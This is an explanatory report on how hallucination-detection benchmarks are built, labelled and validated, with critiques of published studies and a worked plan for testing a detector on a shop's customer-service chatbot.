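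The researchers selected questions on which they expected errors, so the 35% figure is not a natural error rate. By Belikova and Rykov's definitions, TRIVIA+ is arguably semi-natural. The filter also lets through many correct answers, because a full sentence shares little wording with a one-word reference. Only 18.4% of the commercial model's answers were unfaithful. Chen and colleagues found that three detectors performed similarly on answers with ROUGE scores below 0.01 and on those between 0.01 and 0.1. That comparison can't show whether errors in answers scoring above 0.1, which the filter was designed to exclude, would be harder to detect.

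### Requested errors are easy to learn

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small language model, separately on each benchmark's training set. They compared the fine-tuned models with two detectors that needed no training: a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge and SelfCheckGPT, which tests whether repeated answers agree. HaluEval's errors are synthetic, while those in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ are organic.

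| Detector | Measure | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | F1 | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| | AUROC | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge | F1 | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| | AUROC | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | F1 | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |
| | AUROC | 0.906 | 0.586 | 0.795 |

The fine-tuned detector was almost perfect on HaluEval. When the researchers plotted the answers using an entailment classifier's internal representations, HaluEval's false answers were separate from the true ones, but naturally occurring errors were mixed in with correct answers. The detector probably learned to recognize how ChatGPT writes when asked for a false answer.

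However, F1 exaggerates the contrast for the judge. Half of HaluEval's answers are faulty, but the judge's precision and recall imply that only about 18% of the RAGTruth test answers are. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, and for yes-or-no verdicts it equals balanced accuracy. By AUROC, the judge did as well on RAGTruth as on HaluEval. So requested errors seem easy mainly for detectors trained on similar ones.

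HaluEval has 20,000 examples and short sources, and both may have helped the fine-tuned detector, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the errors' origin. Chen and colleagues also used the test answers to choose the thresholds for that detector and SelfCheckGPT, which somewhat inflates both detectors' F1 scores.

### What happens on long sources

All the detectors scored lower when the source had more than 5,000 characters. These are their F1 scores on TRIVIA+:

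| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000–5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |

Prevalence also complicates Chen and colleagues' conclusion that every detector degrades sharply on long sources. In TRIVIA+, 40% of answers with short sources are unfaithful, compared with 28% of those with long ones. If the judge's recall and false-positive rate stayed at their overall values, this difference alone would lower its F1 from about 0.73 to 0.64. The actual drop was about the same size, so there is little evidence that the judge became less accurate on long sources.

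The same calculation for the fine-tuned detector predicts a drop from about 0.70 to 0.61, but the actual drop was from 0.73 to 0.50. That detector probably did get worse, because Chen and colleagues had to leave the longest 16% of examples out of its training data, so it was trained on fewer such sources.

### Errors in real conversations

The questions in TRIVIA+ still come from research datasets. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, used questions that people had asked chatbots for their own purposes. Their benchmark, AuthenHallu, draws on a collection of one million conversations with 25 models that took place between April and August 2023.

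The benchmark contains 400 English conversations, each with two questions and two replies, for a total of 800 replies. Its creators removed unsafe, redacted, duplicate and incomplete conversations, and those with very short or very long questions. They then grouped the questions by topic, dropped groups about writing stories or code, and took the most typical conversations from each remaining group. Three people labelled the first half, where their agreement had a kappa of 0.59, and one of them labelled the rest alone.

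| Error | Closest term in this report | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with facts | Factual error, including fabrication | 157 (19.6%) |
| Conflicts with the user's input | Instruction violation | 85 (10.6%) |
| Conflicts with its own context | Self-contradiction | 9 (1.1%) |
| Any | | 251 (31.4%) |

The models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. Some labels are also debatable. When a user asked how to make amphetamines, the model described the drug instead, and the annotators counted this as a conflict with the input, though many people would call it a reasonable way to avoid a dangerous request.

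Only 9 replies here are labeled as self-contradictory, whereas half of the documents in ContraDoc contradict themselves. With the error rates it had on ContraDoc, GPT-6 Sol would catch about 6 of these 9 replies and wrongly flag about 103 others. Short replies may cause fewer false alarms than long documents. The true number of contradictions may be higher than 9, because each faulty reply is labeled with only one error type.

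Ren and colleagues tested six open-weight models as judges. The best, Qwen3-32B, reached an F1 of 63.9%, or 64.3% when it also had the earlier part of the conversation. Flagging every reply would give an F1 of 48%. Majority votes among the models did no better than Qwen3-32B alone, probably because the models made many of the same mistakes.

### When the labels contain mistakes

To measure the effect of label noise, or mistakes in a benchmark's labels, Chen and colleagues scored the same detectors against several versions of the TRIVIA+ test labels. A language model supplied the labels for one version, and the researchers changed 15% of the human labels for the others. The table shows the results for a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge with three worked examples in its prompt.

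| Test labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People's final labels | 0.692 | 73.8% |
| A language model's labels | 0.929 | 93.0% |
| Individual annotators' dissenting labels replace the final ones | 0.682 | 71.6% |
| Randomly chosen dissenting labels replace the final ones | 0.636 | 68.4% |
| Random flips | 0.613 | 65.6% |

The language model's labels matched the human ones only 74.9% of the time, yet the judge's accuracy was 19 points higher, at 93%, when measured against the model's labels. The labelling model seems to have been the same judge without the worked examples, since the two have identical accuracy and Chen and colleagues leave that version's score on the model's labels blank. If so, the 93% is how often the judge agrees with a slightly different version of itself. The fine-tuned detector, which is less closely related to the judge, gained only 4.5 points of F1.

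Random flips lower a detector's score because they make correct verdicts count as errors. The annotators' dissenting labels lowered it less. Chen and colleagues suggest that these labels fall mostly on difficult cases, where the detector is often wrong anyway. Changing the label in such a case can make a wrong verdict count as correct.

Noise in the training labels mattered less. The fine-tuned detector's F1 was 0.663 with clean labels and between 0.631 and 0.643 with noisy ones. Random flips lowered F1 at least as much as realistic noise did, although Chen and colleagues single out realistic noise as the harmful kind in their introduction. A language model's labels may therefore be good enough for training a detector even where they are unsuitable for testing it.

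### Two criteria behind the same word

Labels can also be wrong because the labeller used a different definition of hallucination from the benchmark's. This is a particular risk for benchmarks built from question answering datasets, whose reference answers are often only a word or a name. Researchers have a model answer the questions, then label its answers automatically by comparing them with the references. Some use a ROUGE-L threshold, such as 0.3 or 0.5, and others use a judge model.

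In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka and colleagues define two criteria that such a comparison might apply. Let R be the reference and c a claim in the answer. R ⊨ c means that the reference supports the claim, R ⊭ c that it doesn't, and R ⊨ ¬c that it contradicts the claim. An answer counts as hallucinated (y = 1) under the following conditions:

faithfulness: y = 1 if the answer contains a claim c with R ⊭ c

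factual correctness: y = 1 if the answer contains a claim c with R ⊨ ¬c, or a specific, checkable claim that is false

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference is "Paris".

| Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris." | Sound | Sound |
| "Lyon." | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| "Paris, founded in 1887." | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
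| "Paris, on the Seine." | Hallucinated | Sound |

The criteria lead to different labels for the last answer because it adds something true that the reference leaves out. Faithfulness suits the shop's chatbot, but it makes little sense when the "source" is a single word that nobody intended as a complete answer.

Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three datasets and had Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B answer each one, which gave 900 answers. One person labelled all of them for factual correctness, checking the reference first and looking up other claims where necessary. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90% of them (kappa 0.81).

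They then gave seven judges the same answers with different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference did not support, and it did not allow outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt stated that a reference does not contradict a detail just by leaving it out. This table shows the kappa between five of the judges and the human labels, first with the faithfulness prompt and then with the factual-correctness prompt.

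| Judge | Answers by Llama-3-8B | Answers by Gemma-2-9B | Answers by Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 → 0.78 | 0.24 → 0.77 | 0.02 → 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.77 | 0.19 → 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 → 0.48 | 0.38 → 0.61 | 0.21 → 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.23 → 0.47 | 0.28 → 0.22 |

GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 of Llama-3-8B's 166 sound answers with the faithfulness prompt, but only 20 with the factual-correctness prompt. The number of errors it missed rose only from 1 to 13. Llama-3-8B was the only judge that started to pass many false answers with the factual-correctness prompt.

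GPT-5.4 may have been following its instructions under the faithfulness prompt rather than judging poorly. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently let true additions pass even though the prompt told it to flag them. Valjakka and colleagues had no human labels for faithfulness, so they couldn't determine which model applied that criterion better.

The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. To test this, they wrote a short version and a structured version of each prompt and ran GPT-5-mini on all 900 answers.

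| Criterion | Kappa, short prompt | Kappa, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Changing the criterion therefore accounted for most of the difference. In another test, they removed the additional details from answers before a judge applied the faithfulness prompt. The judge then flagged 23.2% of sound answers, down from 52.9%, which suggests that true additions had caused many of the false alarms.

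An entailment classifier did worst. With the reference as the premise and a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 468 of the 499 sound answers and missed only 6 of the 401 faulty ones. Its kappa was between 0.03 and 0.05, so its labels were barely better than chance. This may be partly because the premise left out the question. For example, "Paris" alone doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris." Lowering the threshold to 0.01, the best value for these answers, raised kappa only to between 0.22 and 0.40.

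Labels like these would distort the scores of any detector tested on them. Suppose a benchmark used GPT-5.4's faithfulness labels for Llama-3-8B's answers, and a detector flagged exactly the 134 answers with factual errors. The benchmark would count 243 answers as hallucinated, so this perfect detector of factual errors would appear to have 55% recall and about 76% balanced accuracy. A detector that also flagged true additions would score higher. OpenHalDet used GPT-4o-mini to compare answers with references, so it could have this problem to some extent, depending on how GPT-4o-mini treated true additions.

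All the main results rest on one person's labels, and the researchers didn't record how often that person had to look something up. A length limit cut off more than a quarter of the answers (258). On these, GPT-5.4's kappa with the factual-correctness prompt was 0.56, compared with 0.79 on complete answers. Agreement between the two human labelers was also lower, at 0.75 compared with 0.83.

### Asking people to judge again

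When capable models disagree with a benchmark's label, the label may be wrong, as Seo and colleagues found with many fact-checking items. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every summary, gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported words they found.

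At least one of two models disagreed with the original label on 41 of QAGS-C's 235 summaries and 242 of SummEval's 1,600. Two adjudicators separately reviewed all 41 QAGS-C cases and the first 100 SummEval cases, agreeing on 88% and 83% respectively. They then discussed their disagreements and settled any that remained by a majority vote of their two verdicts, the two models' verdicts and the original label.

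| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Both models disagreed with the original label | 21 | 63 |
| Adjudicators sided with the models | 15 (71%) | 55 (87%) |
| Both models found an error that the label didn't | 10 | 34 |
| Adjudicators sided with the models | 9 | 34 |
| Both models found no error but the label did | 11 | 29 |
| Adjudicators sided with the models | 6 | 21 |

With the new labels, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 86.0% to 90.2%, and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. Atasoy and colleagues conclude that one round of annotation may not be enough for this task.

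The main objection is that the adjudicators weren't blind. They saw the original label and both models' reasons and quotes, so a confident explanation may have persuaded them. They were also two of the study's authors and had no previous experience with hallucination research. They accepted 43 of the 44 errors that both models reported, which would be equally likely if they had been persuaded or if the errors were real. Quotes show a reader where to look, and confirming an unsupported detail is much easier than finding one.

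The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears. On the 21 QAGS-C summaries where both models disagreed with the label, changing the label makes both models right. Deciding those labels by coin toss would be expected to raise each model's accuracy by about 4.5 points. In the other disputes only one model disagreed, so changing the label makes one model right and the other wrong, which leaves their average accuracy the same. The models' average gain was 6.4 points, only about two points more than expected from coin tosses.

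A blind design could separate persuasion from real correction:

1. Mix the disputed summaries with others on which the label and both models agreed.
2. Give new readers only the article and the summary, and record their verdicts.
3. Then show them the best case for each verdict, at similar length and without naming who made it, and let them change their minds.
4. For some summaries that careful checking has confirmed to be sound, include a plausible but false report of an error.

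If the readers overturned the original labels in step 2 about as often as Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators did, the labels would very likely be wrong. If they changed their minds only in step 3, accepting the models' reasons but rejecting nearly all the false reports, they would probably be recognizing errors they had overlooked. If they accepted the false reports too, they would be responding to the explanations themselves.

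Atasoy and colleagues kept a summary's original label whenever both models agreed with it, so any mistake that the annotators and both models shared is still in the data. Blind readers could also estimate how common such mistakes are by labeling these undisputed summaries.

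## Building and validating a benchmark for one deployment

A shop can use a public benchmark to decide which detectors to try, but to find out how many invented fees a detector will miss in the shop's chatbot replies, it needs a test set made from those replies. Official guidance is still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency about a draft guide, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

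The shop could proceed as follows:

1. List the errors that matter and what each one costs.
2. Sample real conversations.
3. Write labelling rules that settle the borderline cases.
4. Have two people label every reply independently, and a third settle their disagreements.
5. Insert errors of the types that are too rare to find, and report the results on them separately.
6. Split the replies by source document and date.
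7. Set the detector's threshold on one part and test it on another.
8. Test again when the chatbot, the detector or the documents change.

### Errors and their costs

| Error | Example | Cost of a miss | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The chatbot promises a refund that the policy doesn't offer | The shop may have to pay it | Detector |
| Self-contradiction | "A fee applies. You owe nothing." | The customer has to write again | Detector |
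| Instruction violation | Three sentences instead of two | Very little | Code |

A false alarm takes a few minutes of staff time if a person reads the flagged reply, and does more harm if the shop blocks the reply automatically. The list keeps the shop from using labeling effort on errors that a program can find or that hardly matter.

### How many replies to label

Suppose the shop wants to know its detector's recall to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of faulty replies it needs is

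n = 1.96² × r(1 − r)/0.10²

where r is the recall. The worst case is r = 0.5, which gives 96. If recall is really 90%, 35 would do, but the shop doesn't know that in advance.

Faulty replies are harder to collect than sound ones. If 2% of replies contain a fabrication, the shop has to label about 4,800 random replies to find 96 faulty ones. If two labellers each spend two minutes on every reply, the work takes 320 hours in total. The same sample would contain about 4,700 sound replies, far more than the shop needs to measure the false-positive rate.

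Enriched sampling reduces the labelling work by selecting more replies that are likely to be faulty. Suppose the shop has 10,000 replies and guesses that most fabrications occur where the chatbot mentions an amount or a deadline. It labels 1,000 of those replies and 1,000 others.

| | Mentions an amount or deadline | Other replies |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Labelled replies | 1,000 | 1,000 |
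| Faulty ones among them | 80 | 5 |
| Faulty ones that the detector catches | 60 | 2 |
| Weight (replies that each labelled one represents) | 2 | 8 |

The sample of 2,000 replies contains 85 faulty ones, while a random sample of that size would contain about 40. Its 4.25% error rate therefore overstates the true rate, so the shop has to weight each reply by the number of replies it represents. This gives an estimated 80 × 2 + 5 × 8 = 200 faulty replies among the 10,000, or 2%. Weighted recall is (60 × 2 + 2 × 8)/200 = 68%, compared with 62/85 = 73% without weights.

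Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 85 faulty replies it is 200²/(80 × 2² + 5 × 8²) = 62.5, so they give about as much precision as 62 randomly sampled ones. At that rate, the shop would need about 3,100 labels instead of 4,800 for its 10-point margin.

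The shop could oversample too heavily. If it labelled 1,600 replies that contain an amount or deadline and only 400 others, it would expect to find 130 faulty replies. But two of those would each have a weight of 20, and the effective sample size would be 40, no better than with random sampling.

Pinterest has used enriched sampling every day for over a year to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), a higher risk score from an existing model makes an item more likely to enter the sample, but the score never serves as the item's label. Pinterest adds a small constant to every score so that even the safest-looking items have some chance of selection. Without the constant, reweighting could not account for errors among those items.

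The number of labels that enrichment saves depends on how well the risk score predicts errors. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divide items into groups and sample high-risk items more often within each group. For a digit-recognition model that was wrong about 1% of the time, random sampling would have needed roughly nine times as many labels to estimate the error rate with the same precision. On a credit dataset with a 19% error rate, it would have needed only 1.4 times as many. Neither test involved hallucinations, so a shop should expect the gain to vary.

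The detector under test is a poor choice of risk score for measuring recall, because the errors it misses are all among the replies it passes, which would be sampled least. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, had a similar problem when validating software that checks whether a recommended product exists in a catalogue. In the first round of labelling, the software also chose which catalogue entries the annotator saw. The annotator therefore could not see its misses, and its measured recall was exactly 100% on the catalogue where it makes the most errors. Ravikumar discarded those labels and started again.

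### Labelling rules and labellers

Labellers need everything the chatbot had when it replied: the conversation, the system prompt and the version of the policy page in force that day. They also need rules for cases on which sensible people differ. The shop's rules might include these:

| Case | Ruling |
|---|---|
| The reply gives a true fee that the policy page doesn't mention | Fabrication |
| The reply repeats a date from the customer's message | Supported |
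| "Happy to help with anything else!" | Not a claim |
| "About a month" for 30 days | Supported, unless the customer could miss a deadline because of it |
| The policy changed the day after the reply | Judge by the old policy |

Two people then label each reply without seeing each other's verdicts or the detector's. Where they disagree, a third person reads both reasons and decides. Keeping the original votes and allowing the verdict "ambiguous" lets the shop score the detector with and without the doubtful cases. If many disagreements concern the same kind of reply, the labeling rules need another line to cover it.

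A language model used in place of the second labeller may miss many defective items. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested automatic validators on two collections of sentence pairs, some of which were defective. On one collection, a panel of models agreed with people 94.9% of the time but flagged only 1.7% of pairs, although 5.5% were defective. None of the seven automatic validators was worth more than one human judge.

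### When the detector helps to make the labels

*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra et al., 2025) presents a benchmark for a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on their legal rights. Legal experts held 115 conversations with the chatbot, averaging about seven turns each. The paper's detector, also called HalluDetect, prompts a language model in stages. It retrieves twice as many legal documents as the chatbot used, summarizes the earlier conversation and lists suspicious statements. It then scores the severity of each statement from 1 to 5 and drops any that score below 4.

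| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 27.9% | 98.4% |
| LettuceDetect | 30.6% | 96.9% |
| HalluDetect with Llama-3.1-8B | 54.6% | 80.6% |
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 94.3% |

The two small classifiers flagged polite phrases, suggestions and questions because the legal documents did not contain them. In a conversation about an injury at a tattoo parlour, LettuceDetect flagged the chatbot's question about whether the customer had any evidence. Both classifiers were built for single answers, so a team using them on conversations would need to filter out sentences that make no claim. HalluDetect made a similar mistake when it flagged an email address that the user had supplied earlier.

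HalluDetect's reported recall is probably too high because annotators made the labels by reviewing its output. They marked each detection as right or wrong and added any errors they noticed it had missed, so the recall figure leaves out errors that both they and HalluDetect overlooked.

ByteDance used human checks to train a detector for its customer service. Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, describe a loop in which the current detector judges each reply and its verdict determines who checks it:

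- If the detector flags the reply, a person checks it. Confirmed errors become training examples with a written reason, and false alarms become "hard" examples of sound replies.
- If the detector passes the reply, strong general language models check it. If they agree, it becomes an "easy" sound example. If they don't, the researchers discard it.

This directs human review to where the detector can learn most about its false alarms. The process is weaker on replies that pass, because if the detector and the general models miss the same error, the faulty reply enters the training data as sound and no person reads it. Discarding disagreements also removes some of the hardest cases. A team that copies this process should also have people read a random sample of the passed replies.

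Gao and colleagues tested their safety detectors on 5,000 human-labeled instances, and the hallucination detector agreed with the labels 82.6% of the time. They don't report recall or the share of faulty replies, so it is unclear how many hallucinations the detector misses. The types of hallucination in their 1,000-case benchmark also suggest how uneven they are in practice, with 481 factual errors but only 54 logical inconsistencies.

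### Inserted errors for rare types

If only one reply in 200 contradicts itself, finding 96 real examples would take about 19,000 random replies. The shop can instead take 100 sound replies and insert a contradiction into each. It should also make harmless edits to another 100, so that a detector can't identify the contradictions just from signs of editing. Matched pairs of true and false claims serve the same purpose for fabrications.

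Results on inserted errors belong in a separate row from results on real ones. Suppose the detector catches 90 of the 100 inserted contradictions but only 3 of 8 real ones. The pooled recall of 86% would reflect the errors the shop inserted more than those its chatbot made. The 38% recall on real errors is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 69%, but it is the only figure that measures how well the detector works on real replies. Estimates of how common an error is should also exclude inserted errors.

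### Splitting, tuning and testing

Many customers ask the same question, so a chatbot's replies contain near-copies. If the shop split them at random, almost the same reply would appear in both parts, and a threshold or prompt tuned on one would look better than it is on the other. Splitting by page and date avoids this:

| | Replies before October | Replies from October on |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation, delivery and returns pages | Tuning | Test: familiar pages, new replies |
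| Warranty and gift-card pages | Unused | Test: new pages, new replies |

Results on familiar pages better predict how the detector will perform next month, while results on new pages show how it may perform when the shop adds a policy. Measuring recall separately for each part of the data requires faulty replies in each part, so a small shop with one policy page may have to split by date alone.

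The shop uses the tuning part to pick a threshold that suits its costs, such as one that flags 3% of sound replies. It then fixes the threshold, the prompt and the detector's version, and runs the detector on the test part once. If the test part has 1,000 sound replies, flagging between about 2% and 4% of them is consistent with the target. If the shop adjusts the threshold after seeing the test result, the test part has become tuning data, and the shop needs a new test part.

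Replies about the same page also tend to share errors, so ordinary margins of error are too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handled a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole papers, rather than individual items, and recalculating the result each time. The shop could resample whole conversations or pages.

### A detector that flags everything

Before trusting a detector's test score, the shop should compare it with the score of a detector that gives every reply the same verdict. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) used a Gemini model to judge descriptions of chest X-rays and checked its judgments against human labels on 210 descriptions.

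| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 171 | 1 | 172 |
| Sound | 34 | 4 | 38 |

The judge's F1 was 0.907, but flagging all 210 descriptions as faulty would have given 0.901. The judge passed only 4 of the 38 sound descriptions, and its balanced accuracy was 55%. This suggests that its kappa was low (0.150) because it hardly separated sound descriptions from faulty ones. Wang and Li instead call the low kappa an artifact of the high share of faulty descriptions and treat F1 as the main measure. Their figures for severe errors depend mostly on this judge, but their overall hallucination rates come from a keyword method that agreed with people much better (kappa 0.870).

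When errors are rare, a detector that passes everything can still agree closely with human labels. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) set a minimum of 90% agreement with human labels in advance, and its detection pipeline reached 96%. That result couldn't distinguish the pipeline from a judge that called every citation real. A further, more informative check on 73 fabricated citations put recall at 78%, with an interval from 67% to 86%.

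### What prevalence does to precision

When errors are rare, two detectors with equal balanced accuracy can differ greatly in precision. An example is a set of 10,000 replies, 200 of them faulty, checked by two detectors with the opposite error profiles that Liu and colleagues measured.

| | Misses 5.9%, wrongly flags 28.8% | Misses 31.5%, wrongly flags 3.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty replies caught | 188 | 137 |
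| Faulty replies missed | 12 | 63 |
| Sound replies flagged | 2,822 | 314 |
| All flags | 3,010 | 451 |
| Precision | 6% | 30% |

The stricter detector catches 51 more errors but raises about 2,560 more flags, or about 50 for each additional error caught. If a person reads every flag, the stricter detector is worth choosing only if a missed error costs the shop more than about 50 reviews do. That might be true of a promised refund of several hundred dollars, but not of a wrong delivery date.

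A study of mental-health chatbots shows how easily prevalence can distort a comparison. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) collected 4,418 messages, each paired with a chatbot's reply. Three people from different groups, such as clinicians, patients and caregivers, labeled each pair, and a senior expert decided when they disagreed. Only 87 replies, or 1.97%, contained a hallucination, such as an invented drug called "Anxiolyze-500".

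They tested language models as judges, and classifiers trained on features that a language model had extracted, such as how plausible the named entities were and how much the reply hedged. The last column gives the share of test replies that must have been faulty, calculated from each detector's recall, precision and accuracy.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Implied share of faulty replies |
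|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 9.3% | 100% | 54.6% | 50% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 15.4% | 14.6% | 93.6% | 4% |
| o3 as judge | 7.6% | 10.7% | 94.3% | 4% |
| Feature classifier | 67.3% | 76.7% | 75.1% | 47% |

The judges missed between 85% and 92% of the hallucinations. This miss rate does not depend on prevalence, and it is a strong reason not to use an untested judge in a specialized field.

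Hussain and colleagues say that the feature classifier achieves an F1 of 0.717 under realistic imbalance, but their figures imply that about half of the test replies were faulty, which fits the balanced sampling they describe. The classifier wrongly flagged roughly a fifth of the sound replies. At the true prevalence of 1.97%, its precision would fall from 77% to about 6% or 7%, so someone would have to read about 15 flagged replies to find each hallucination. It would still catch far more hallucinations than the judges. A simpler classifier that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, came fairly close, with an F1 of 0.661.

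### From the flagged rate to the true error rate

The shop may also want to know what share of all replies is faulty, without reading them all. It can estimate this from p, the share that the detector flags. If θ is the true error rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

p = rθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (r − f)θ

and therefore

θ = (p − f)/(r − f)

This correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on disease screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. The more lenient detector in the example flags 451 of 10,000 replies, so the estimate is (0.0451 − 0.032)/(0.685 − 0.032) = 2.0%, which matches the true rate.

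The estimated error rate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate f. If f were 4.2% instead of 3.2%, the same 451 flags would give an estimate of only 0.5%. If f were 5%, the estimate would be negative. Ravikumar got negative estimates for three of four corrected rates in one catalogue, which had only three labelled examples of invented titles.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the uncertainty. With n replies judged by the detector, and hand labels for m₀ sound and m₁ faulty ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

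[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁]/(r − f)²

Suppose the shop has labelled 500 sound and 100 faulty replies. For the lenient detector, the estimate is then 2.0% with a margin of ±2.4 points. For the strict one, the margin is ±6.1 points. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, such as ten replies of each kind, to work out how to divide the remaining labels. For a rare error, most of these labels should go to sound replies.

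But labelling 600 random replies and counting the faulty ones would give a margin of ±1.1 points without a detector. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than such a count. A judge that is equally accurate on sound and faulty answers must be more than about 89% accurate when a fifth of answers are faulty, and more than 98% accurate when 2% are. In their test on human preferences between chatbots, none of seven current judges was accurate enough. Counting by hand is therefore the better choice for the shop if it needs only a single estimate of a rare error.

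The correction is more useful for tracking changes. If the share of flagged replies rises from 4.5% to 5.8% in a month, the true error rate has risen by about 1.3/0.653 = 2.0 points. As long as the detector's error rates have stayed the same, an error in f affects both months equally and cancels out.

Another method, PPI++, starts from the hand count and uses the detector only to adjust it:

estimate = share faulty in the labelled sample + λ × (share flagged among all replies − share flagged in the labelled sample)

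Suppose 2.2% of 1,000 random labelled replies are faulty, and the lenient detector flags 4.9% of that sample but 4.5% of all replies. The sample seems to have a slightly higher share of faulty replies than the full set, so the estimate should be lowered by the 0.4-point difference multiplied by a weight, λ. The best λ for this detector is about 0.30, which gives 2.2% − 0.30 × 0.4%, or about 2.1%. This adjustment improves the estimate about as much as 24% more labels would, or 4% more with the strict detector. For a poor detector, λ is near zero, so using one does little harm. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this method the most dependable of those tested.

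Pinterest reports the uncorrected rate until the false-positive rate, f, reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, and then applies the correction. Dobi and colleagues note that when the true rate is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% already makes about half of all detections false, so they tune their prompts mainly to avoid false alarms. The shop's detector has an f of 3.2% and a measured rate of 4.5%, which puts f far above a tenth of the measured rate.

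### What validation can show

Agreement with experts shows that the detector applies the labelling rules as people do, but it is only as reliable a measure as the experts' agreement with one another. Hussain and colleagues scored individual annotators against the final labels. Even after they removed the lowest scorers, licensed mental-health providers had an average F1 of 0.426 and members of the public 0.667. Each annotator saw few hallucinations, so the ranking of the two groups may mean little, but the low scores suggest that a single expert's judgment is a weak standard for this task.

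Another test is whether the detector can tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The shop can make a bad one by removing the policy page from the chatbot's prompt, then check that the share of flagged replies rises. In *HalluDetect*, the detector found 0.82 hallucinations per turn from a basic chatbot and 0.42 from one that divides the work among several specialized agents. The difference is in the expected direction, but nobody labelled those simulated conversations by hand, so it could partly reflect how each chatbot writes.

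A detector that passes such a test with a large gap may still miss a small one. If a chatbot's error rate rose from 2% to 3%, the share of replies that the lenient detector flags would rise only from 4.5% to 5.2%. To detect this increase reliably, the shop would need to run the detector on about 17,000 replies from each version.

The hardest thing to show is that the detector's results predict later failures, such as complaints and disputed charges. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that agreement with human labels can't establish this. In the paper's example of a support chatbot, the evaluation measures whether each reply resolves the customer's problem under the shop's policy, while the company cares whether customers contact support again within seven days or need a human agent. To know whether the first predicts the second, the company needs a record of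 how past changes to the chatbot affected both.

Such a record is noisy. In Schultzberg's worked example, changes in the evaluation explain 60% of the variation in real outcomes, but measurement error reduces the apparent figure to 24%. The true relationship can also be weak. In 183 past experiments from the website Upworthy, the evaluation score predicted real outcomes so poorly that Schultzberg's rule would have sent every change to a live test. Few shops make enough changes to build a record like this, but a shop can still check whether customers who received a flagged reply complain more often over the following weeks than customers who asked similar questions and received a reply that passed.

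### Testing again after a change

A validation result is specific to the complete setup that was tested. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system, lists the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings and threshold as parts of that setup. The chatbot and its documents are also part of it.

| Change | What the shop has to redo |
|---|---|
| New detector, prompt or threshold | Run it on the existing test replies; the labels are still valid |
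| New chatbot model or system prompt | Sample and label new replies |
| New or revised policy page | Sample and label new replies about that page |

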